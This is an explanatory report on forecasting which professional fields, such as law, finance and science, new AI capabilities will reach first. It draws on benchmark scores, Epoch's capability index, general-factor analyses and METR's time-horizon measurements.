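# Predicting Which Expert Fields New AI Capabilities Will Appear In

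## What does it mean to predict where an AI capability will appear?

Predicting where an AI capability will appear means forecasting which kinds of skilled work future AI models will be able to do, before anyone has tested them on that work. These models are general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, that take in text, images and files and produce text, code and documents. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of these at a given date. An *expert field* is an area of work that normally requires professional training, such as law, finance or a science. A *capability* is something a model can do under good conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

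Developers target a limited set of tests when they build a model. The model also changes what AI can do in fields that nobody was measuring, and people in those fields tend to find out afterwards. Predicting these changes requires using existing test scores to infer how well AI will do untested work, and that inference is unreliable even within a single profession.

### An exam and a client file

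Law offers a fairly clean comparison, because one testing company, Vals AI, has run the same model on published legal questions and on unpublished legal work. The published questions come from LegalBench, a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) use LegalBench to check a model they trained for legal and tax work, and they count 89,485 items in the benchmark's 162 tasks. Most are classification problems. In one, the model reads a clause from a website's privacy policy and answers yes or no to whether it describes how long the company stores user information. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard, dated 13 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 88.30%, a quarter of a point behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.

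The unpublished work comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes each task as an instruction, a client's papers and a piece of work for review. In a public sample on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard from another testing company, the model reads the contracts in the data room for an acquisition and writes a report for the deal team on the clauses that restrict a change of ownership. Harvey keeps another 120 tasks private, which span 24 practice areas from mergers to bankruptcy (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon has the best result of 44 models, completing 27.08% of those private tasks.

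Much of the fall from 88% to 27% may come from the marking, so we can't treat it as the difference between knowing the published answers and being able to do the job. Harvey uses *all-or-nothing grading*, which gives credit only if the work meets every requirement, and Gemini 4 Argon met 96.30% of the individual requirements. If a task had 35 requirements and the model met each with an independent chance of 96.3%, it would complete about 27% of such tasks. Real failures probably cluster, so this only shows that the two figures are compatible. The private tasks are also much longer than the LegalBench items, and two scores aren't enough to separate the effects of length, secrecy and marking. The stricter figure still matters to a law firm, because if a report is missing one clause, a lawyer has to find out which one.

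The order of the models changes too. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than Grok 4.7 on LegalBench (86.99% to 84.39%) but lower on the private files (12.08% to 18.33%). One reason may be that LegalBench is close to *saturation*, the point at which leading models all score too high for a benchmark to separate them. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, is still within 2.6 points of the top LegalBench score.

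AI models have progressed further on professional exams. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification, a standard credential for investment professionals, has three levels of exam. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 980 mock questions, and Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 97.6% of the Level I questions correctly. In law, Descrybe's press release *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that three general-purpose models each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 bar exam questions. Descrybe sells a rival product, so it had no incentive to overstate these models' scores.

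Such results do not directly measure how well a model performs in practice. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of models on Indian legal exams, lists as a limitation that public exams are proxies for courtroom practice and may miss some of its complexity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence with over 100 expert contributors, use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

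### How developers make a model, and what a score measures

Bengio and colleagues describe two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. This process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model learns a broad base of information. The same training data can include contracts, company accounts and chemistry papers.

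Post-training then refines the result. Its best-known technique is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which developers score a model's attempts and strengthen the behaviour that scored high. RL works most directly on a *verifiable task*, one whose result people can check easily and reliably, often with a program. Writing a proof or a piece of code often qualifies, but writing a memo on litigation strategy mostly doesn't. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI credits pre-training and reinforcement learning together, along with alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended.

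Because pre-training is broad, it gives some reason to expect fields to improve together, while the selectivity of reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect them to improve at different rates. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. How much the selectivity matters depends on *transfer*, which is improvement in one field caused by training in another. In one small example, Chen and colleagues further trained an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, with an emphasis on law, tax and journalism. Its score rose from 70.6% to 85.7% on Harvey's legal tasks and from 53.0% to 75.3% on tests of handling long documents, a skill that would help in many fields. Its programming score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%.

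The choice of tests also introduces selection. A *targeted benchmark* is one whose score developers deliberately try to raise, and launch announcements roughly indicate which benchmarks these are. In the opening paragraph of its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI reports scores for research mathematics (98% on FrontierMath Tier 4) and hacking (100% on ExploitBench). It gives no scores there for law or finance, although it claims the lead in "professional work".

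Any score also depends on *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a November 2026 model, on Harvey's private tasks at several "effort" settings, which govern how much the model computes before it finishes. It scored 8.1% at medium effort, at a cost of $2.49 a task, and 15.0% at maximum effort, at $6.35 a task. A forecaster who saw the medium score one month and the maximum score the next could easily have announced a breakthrough, even though the model was the same. Artificial Analysis also gives no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication, so its scores are not comparable with those of Vals AI.

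The methods that elicit a capability well also change as models do. Patel and colleagues reran GPT-4, a 2023 model, on the CFA's Level II exam, which has a pass mark of 60%. It failed with 55.7% when it had to answer directly and passed with 69.9% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. The same instruction slightly lowered Gemini 3.0 Pro's multiple-choice scores but raised its written-answer score from 86.6% to 92.0%. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because an AI model marked the written answers, and AI markers tend to favour longer ones.

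Adoption, meaning what people use AI for, is a third, separate thing. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading systems each week, and that over half the population uses AI in some countries but probably under 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Those gaps reflect people and institutions far more than differences between models. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence of capability, because a profession can ignore a capable model for years or rely on a model for work the model does badly.

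### How capable, when, and in which field

An AI forecast may predict how capable the best models will be, when they will reach a stated level of capability, or which expert field a capability will appear in. A forecaster can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another.

The best-known trend in the subject comes from the research organisation METR, which measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. Extending the trend predicts both a level of capability and a date, for instance that models will manage day-long tasks by a given month. But the tasks behind it come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several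 orders of magnitude. A forecaster could therefore predict next year's software horizon exactly and still not know the horizon for tax law.

People can also forecast where a capability will appear without forecasting when. For example, an *exposure score* estimates, from a job's task descriptions, how much of the job AI could do or speed up. The scores rank occupations, but they need not include dates. Someone could correctly predict that models will handle contract review before portfolio management and still be wrong by five years about when each will happen.

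An organisation usually asks first where a capability will appear, because it can act only in its own field. It can partly do without a predicted date if it sets a *trigger*, a measured result that it has agreed in advance will set off a specific action. It then needs a good test more than an accurate date. For example, a bank might decide that a named team will redesign the review process when a model completes 80% of the bank's own credit-file tests.

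### Three meanings of "simultaneous"

Whether science, law and finance advance together sounds like a question with one answer. It has at least three, because "together" can mean any of the following:

- Same date: the fields cross some useful level, say half of all tasks done correctly, at the same time.
- Same rate: the fields improve equally fast, perhaps from different starting points.
- Same release: the fields all jump when a particular new model comes out.

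Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the legal AI company Legora compared it with the previous model on its own tests. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that performance rose by nearly 40% on a workflow built around financial statements, but by about 3% on average across all of Legora's tasks. These are a vendor's figures on private tests, and the workflow may be an outlier, so they show only that one release can bring very uneven gains.

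A simple formula makes the three meanings easier to keep apart. The logistic model gives the chance *p* that an AI model succeeds at a task from two numbers, the model's *ability* and the task's *difficulty*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 88% when ability is 2 units higher, and 12% when ability is 2 units lower.

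Suppose each field has a single typical difficulty: 0 for science, 2 for law and 3 for finance. Suppose also that one ability, common to all three, starts at 0 and rises steadily by 2 units a year. These numbers are invented and don't describe the real fields.

| Field (invented numbers) | Difficulty | Success at start | Success after 1 year | Success after 2 years | Crosses 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
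| Science | 0 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 0 months |
| Law | 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 12 months |
| Finance | 3 | 5% | 27% | 73% | 18 months |

A field crosses 50% when ability reaches its difficulty, so the waiting time is the difficulty divided by the yearly rise in ability. That gives one year for law (2/2) and a year and a half for finance (3/2). The fields in the table cross 50% at different times even though one common ability drives them all, so different crossing times don't prove that fields advance for separate reasons.

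The percentages are just as misleading as a guide to rate. Ability rises equally fast in every field throughout, yet in the first year finance gains 22 points while science and law gain 38 each, and in the second year finance gains 46 points, law 38 and science only 10. Someone watching the scores would think AI was improving slowest in finance in the first year and had suddenly taken off there in the second. The gains differ because the curve is S-shaped, steepest at 50% and flat at both ends. Whether this also explains real "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear all at once, is a separate dispute.

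The same is true of a single release. If a new model raised ability from 1 to 2, success would go from 73% to 88% in science, from 27% to 50% in law and from 12% to 27% in finance. Every field would improve on the same day, and law would improve most because its success rate happened to be near the middle of the range.

The dates also depend on what success rate counts as useful. If a profession can only use a model that succeeds 90% of the time, ability has to exceed difficulty by about 2.2 units. This makes every date in the last column 13 months later but doesn't change the gaps between fields.

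METR applies the same curve to real measurements, using the time a human expert needs for a task as a proxy for its difficulty. The curve leaves out differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate in a field can therefore mean that a model does half the tasks reliably and always fails the rest, which is a different situation for an employer from a 50% chance of success on every task.

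The invented example depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that one ability serves every field. If that were strictly true, models would rank in the same order in every field, apart from chance. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) found that the order varied even within law. In May 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each led in different groups of practice areas. But the best model completed only 7.1% of tasks overall, so a few tasks could have decided each lead. A fairer test would look across many models and many benchmarks for a *general capability factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores.

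The other assumption is that somebody knows how difficult each field is. Testers can estimate a field's difficulty from results on a good benchmark, but if nobody has measured the field, even a perfect forecast of AI ability wouldn't tell us whether AI will become capable in it before or after other fields.

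## Do test scores in different fields rise together?

Test scores in different fields do rise together over the years. Models that do well on mathematics benchmarks also tend to do well on programming and reasoning benchmarks. It is much less clear whether scores jump at the same releases, which matters more to someone waiting for a new capability in their own field.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared benchmarks in pairs. For each pair, it took the models with scores on both and calculated a rank correlation. This is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Across 17 benchmarks, the median was 0.73. Sorting the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other" gave a median of 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different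 categories. (In its notes on method, Epoch counts 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures. In its newsletter, Epoch AI also counts 15 but has 0.79 within categories, so the swap is probably a slip.)

So a mathematics benchmark predicts how models will rank in coding nearly as well as another coding benchmark would. But the samples are small. Some pairs of benchmarks may share only five models, and swapping the best and worst of five changes a correlation of 1 to −0.6. Law and finance have no category of their own, so extending the result to them is a guess.

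### How Epoch turns many benchmarks into one number

Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because their results agree in this way. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch's article of the same name compares it to chess, where puzzles as well as players can have ratings.

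Few models have been tested on all the benchmarks, so the method relies on overlaps. Suppose model A has been tested only on an old benchmark and model C only on a new one. If model B has been tested on both, its two scores give an idea of how much harder the new one is, and that makes A and C comparable. The formula is the logistic curve from the previous section, except that it multiplies the gap between capability and difficulty by a slope that differs between benchmarks.

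Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical program that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope at once, using only the benchmark scores and no assumptions about release dates, developers or computing power. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

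How quickly a single benchmark's score rises with capability depends heavily on its slope. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML one of 0.08. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The best model's ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, going from 20% to 80% would take about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML, even though the same ability drives both scores.

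None of this proves that there is only one ability, because the formula assumes there is. The index correlates strongly with most of the benchmarks (the median correlation is 0.90), but it is calculated from those same benchmarks, and the lowest correlation is 0.46. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. A law firm that relied on the ECI to choose a legal model could therefore overlook a good one.

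Epoch publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't be used to find out whether fields improve equally fast. They can only show a one-off jump in a field, or one family of models moving ahead of or behind its general rating.

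### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, tests the single-ability picture with principal component analysis. This technique looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It then looks for another weighted sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Epoch went through these steps:

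1. It kept only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores.
2. Where a model had results at several reasoning settings, it took the best score on each benchmark.
3. It filled in missing scores (a step called imputation) from the five most similar models, giving closer matches more weight. Before doing so, it put the percentages through a logit transform, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.
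4. It ran the analysis on the completed table and compared the size of each component with what random data of the same shape would give.

The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, among the benchmarks that made up most of it. A model that scores high on this component is therefore good at more or less everything, and Epoch calls it "general capability". Imputation may slightly overstate its share of the variance, since scores filled in from similar models tend to follow the existing pattern.

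The second component was only borderline larger than expected by chance. It gave positive weights to agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a long task such as operating a computer, and negative weights to two vision tests and to FrontierMath Tier 4. A high score therefore indicates a model that is good at agentic work but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest, including GPT-5, were all OpenAI's.

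That profile has since changed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that Claude models still did better in software than their general ratings implied. In mathematics, however, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within a point of their general ratings, where earlier Claude models had fallen further short. A developer's models can catch up in a field where they lag within a few releases.

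*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also found that a single general factor predicts models' answers well, but less well than a structure that adds benchmark-specific factors. It compared six factor structures using more than 4,000 open models, which anyone can download. One structure had only a general factor, another had a separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark, and a third had a general factor plus a specific one for each benchmark. The paper measured how well each structure predicted held-out answers using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The general factor alone reached 0.90 and the combined structure 0.95. The unrelated factors also reached 0.95, but they fitted the correlations between answers worst of all six. Many of the models are variants of a few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 independently built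 models would.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used more recent models and tests closer to professional work. The data come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and cover 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. Zhu removed each of these four in turn and tried to predict it from the other eleven:

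| Information used for the prediction | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

A simple average therefore provides most of the predictive accuracy, and extra dimensions add a little. That small gain became a loss when Zhu used decision-tree methods, although these predicted less well overall. The test is also easier than forecasting a new field, because Zhu could use the other three professional benchmarks to predict the fourth. Someone forecasting a field that nobody has measured wouldn't have them.

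The most ambitious alternative is *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. It estimates four abilities for each model: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. Using four abilities predicts left-out scores much better than using one. But scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs gave different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, including that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. This assumption is sensible, but it makes the result poor evidence on whether abilities rise together.

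### Correlated scores and correlated gains

All of these results concern levels, meaning how high the models score. Whether fields jump at the same release depends on changes, meaning how much the scores rise from one release to the next. Levels can correlate almost perfectly while changes do the opposite, as in this invented example:

| Release (invented numbers) | Science score | Law score | Gain in science | Gain in law |
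|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 35 | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| 3 | 45 | 33 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 62 | 41 | 17 | 8 |
| 5 | 70 | 58 | 8 | 17 |

The science and law scores have a correlation of about 0.98. A rank correlation like Epoch's would be exactly 1, because both scores rise with every release. But their gains from one release to the next have a correlation of about −0.98, because science gains most when law gains least. In total, science gains 50 points and law gains 48, so the two fields improve at almost the same average rate, though their large gains never come in the same release.

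In these numbers, each big gain in law comes one release after a big gain in science. For example, science scores rose 17 points at release 4, and law scores rose 17 points at release 5. A law firm that expected both to jump at release 4 would have been wrong about law. A real lag like this would be very useful to a forecaster, but the correlation of 0.98 doesn't show it, and four gains would be far too few to tell it from luck.

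The scores correlate so well because both go up over time, and Epoch AI warns that this trend also inflates correlations in real data. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Its data for Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024. Those models are closer in ability, so their ranking can vary more from one benchmark to another.

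### Removing the time trend

One remedy is to fit a line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then correlate models' distances above or below the lines. This tests whether a model that scores high for its release date in one field also does so in others. In the invented example, the correlation changes from 0.98 to −0.97.

Real scores, however, still correlate across fields after the time trend is removed. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adjusted the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge in this way. All ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71, while the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer gives the average correlation before the adjustment as 0.82, but that figure appears to come from a wider set of eight benchmarks.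 For these five, a first component with 90% of the variance implies an average closer to 0.87, so time probably explains more of the agreement than Krakauer suggests.

Krakauer's models are mostly from 2023 and 2024, and leading models have since come close to the ceiling on several of the benchmarks. In Zhu's data from July 2026, removing the time trend lowered the general factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change is wide, running from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7 points. When each model was counted once instead of once per effort setting, the share started higher and fell by 24.1 points. A general factor remains in both versions, but it isn't yet possible to say precisely how much of it is due to the passage of time.

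Model size is another reason scores rise together. Developers release small models alongside large ones, and the small ones tend to score lower on every test. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor among open models appeared to be largely a proxy for size. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in that study from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu also found that adjusting for both date and training compute (the amount of computation used in training) had no stronger effect than adjusting for date alone, but could check this on only 58 models.

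None of these studies correlates the gains in different fields from one release to the next. Even after all the adjustments, scores in different fields could correlate because one developer's models were better than another's at everything, even if each developer improved science in one release and law in the next. A direct test would run a developer's successive flagship models on the same science, law and finance benchmarks, at the same settings, and correlate the gains. This would require many releases, and many benchmarks saturate before then. The industry indices compared in the section on science, law and finance may eventually supply the data.

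### One ability, or many separate purchases?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. On the "deep" view, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. On the "contingent" view, models can have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Scores would then rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers pay to improve them all.

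These views make different predictions about fields that nobody is measuring. If the deep view is right, an AI that improves at mathematics and coding will also improve at insurance law, even if no developer has thought about insurance law. The contingent view predicts that AI will improve at insurance law only when someone pays for it to. But both views predict that scores will rise on all the benchmarks developers care about, so we can't tell from benchmark scores alone which view is right.

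History has examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models, which learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text, went on to beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch thinks the heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, but developers might spend that money even if training in one field helped in many others.

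After Krakauer subtracted the general component from five benchmark scores, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction alone could produce this average. It leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero, so when one is high the others have to be low on average, and if the remainders are about equally large, their average correlation is −0.25. The average is therefore no evidence for Krakauer's conclusion that models trade some skills off against others. Competition mathematics and hard science questions stayed positively correlated, which is more informative because it suggests that they share something beyond general capability.

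Psychologists have argued about the same problem in humans for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence", *g*, to explain it. Nobody seriously disputes the correlations, but according to Krakauer, psychologists disagree about whether *g* is a cause, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain, or only a summary of the scores. If it is a summary, it is like an average of share prices, which rises when most shares rise but doesn't cause them to.

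Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on different tests could all correlate, and so produce a general factor, without a general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, all equally important, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. A later theory, mutualism, holds that developing one ability helps develop others, which would also produce correlations without a single cause.

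Thomson's theory suggests a possibility between the deep and contingent views. Reviewing a contract and checking a company's accounts might both require a model to read long documents and follow detailed instructions. Training that improved those skills would help in both fields, while training in case law would help only in law. If so, a forecaster would need to know which skills a field shares with the fields developers are working on, and a general rating wouldn't provide that.

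A general factor can also appear in AI models' scores for reasons that don't apply to people. Developers train different models on overlapping text and design each model to beat the last one, often on known benchmarks. The general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human test scores. Researchers often find a higher share for AI models, but because of how the models are developed, this is not stronger evidence of a single cause.

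Epoch AI suggests testing the two views by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure it wasn't in the training data, and checking whether it correlates with general capability. If models improve at something no developer has worked on, that would be evidence for the deep view. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which would bias the choice of test.

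In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. Models had to complete patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens without rechecking empty ones, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Results on these tests correlated positively with results on standard benchmarks, but the researchers concluded that the tests also measure distinct abilities. Performance could depend heavily on presentation. In one version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images alone and 0.99 when the same information came with text.

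Supporters of either view could cite this result. Only ten models were given the three tests, and the original versions are decades old, so the models' training data probably included writing about them. Experiments that train a model in one field and test it in another give better evidence about the cause. The section on why some fields advance before others covers those experiments.

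## Does AI take on longer tasks at the same pace in every field?

The pace probably differs between fields, although the clearest exception so far is self-driving, which is outside the professions. A 2025 comparison found that the length of task AI could complete grew at similar rates in science questions, mathematics, programming, and using websites and desktop software, but much more slowly in self-driving. The comparison did not include law or finance. A larger study covered both and found that a task's length hardly affected whether AI could do it, so length may be the wrong thing to forecast in those fields.

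### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR measured its original time horizons on software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, extends the idea to nine existing benchmarks and to records of Tesla's self-driving software. METR took published scores, estimated how long the tasks would take people, and calculated the time horizon that would produce those scores, so it ran almost no new tests.

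The calculation depends on how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR measures this slope in log-odds, which are the "ability minus difficulty" of the logistic formula in the first section. On METR's own tasks, doubling the length lowers a model's log-odds by about 0.6 on average. METR estimated the slope for other benchmarks from results for individual tasks or for easy and hard groups, and assumed 0.6 if a benchmark had only an overall score.

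Many of the task lengths were rough guesses. For a set of competition mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on practice questions, getting 24 of 28 right. For programming puzzles, he allowed 8, 20 or 40 minutes depending on difficulty, based on how long similar puzzles had taken him while preparing for job interviews. In self-driving, an hour on the road without the driver taking over counted as success at an hour-long task.

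AI's time horizons on science questions, mathematics and software were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Its horizons for computer use (operating websites and desktop software) were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, so at four months per doubling it would take just under two years to reach software's current level. METR also estimated that computer use was about two years behind.

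Tesla's self-driving horizon shows that a field can fall further behind software, which makes forecasting harder. It doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate it would grow 2.3 times in two years, while a horizon that doubled every four months would grow 64 times. The figure may not represent self-driving well, because METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, and drivers may switch Tesla's software on only where they expect it to work.

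METR had only one field with short horizons, computer use, so it couldn't tell whether AI usually catches up in such fields or stagnates. METR notes that its benchmarks mostly lacked the key skills for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. They also left out law and finance. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. Researchers may also favor fields where they expect progress soon when they build benchmarks, which would over-represent fast-moving fields in the sample.

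METR also excluded fields from its main analysis if task length had little effect on success. It dropped a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length lowered the log-odds of success by less than 0.25. This rule excluded video understanding, where Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR found no field where time horizons clearly grew slower than exponentially, but that finding covers only fields where longer tasks are noticeably harder.

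### Where METR's measurements stand now

The horizons from July 2025 are now out of date. METR hasn't repeated the comparison across fields, but it has kept updating its software series, and some updates changed the estimates for models that had already been measured. The larger task set METR (2026) introduced in January lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

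METR's latest evaluations, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), cover abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but they suggest that even within one field, progress on verifiable tasks is a poor guide to performance on tasks that require judgment.

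Time horizons measured on tests may also overstate what models can do at work. In the November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But staff may give harder work to better models, which would make growth look slower than it was.

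### Thousands of tasks graded by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT's FutureTech research group, covers a much wider range of work. It contrasts two ways AI could take over tasks. If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, progress comes as a crashing wave, in which AI goes quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to completing nearly all of them. If the decline is shallow, progress is a rising tide, in which success rates increase gradually for short and long tasks alike.

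The researchers started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out 11,768 of its 18,786 tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed to do the task. One four-hour example is to write a 10–12 slide report on a late software project. A one-week example is to design a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturing firm, with a budget of $150,000.

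The study used 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and limited each answer to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded five models' answers to each example on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written the answers. An answer succeeded if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would find it minimally sufficient without edits. Half of the grades were for tasks that workers thought would take them more than 2.75 hours.

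The first version of the paper came out in April 2026 and the revision in July. The revision has more than three times as many grades:

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET tasks | Over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Grades | Over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Change in log-odds when a task is ten times longer | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Success rate in legal jobs | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| Steepest slope in any job family | −0.93 | −0.39 |
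| Time for the horizon to double | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
| Projected success on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The main result, that success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, still held. Mertens and colleagues report that on tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Their projections assume that progress continues at this pace and use no data from models released after August 2025. They regard the projections as an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep growing as fast.

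### Law, science and finance in the survey

Legal jobs had the lowest success rate of the 22 job families in both versions. In July it was 49.8%, compared with 54.8% in life, physical and social science and 55.6% in business and financial operations. Longer tasks don't explain why law came last, because the legal examples took workers less time on average (10.1 hours) than the science examples (16.3 hours) or the business ones (13.7 hours).

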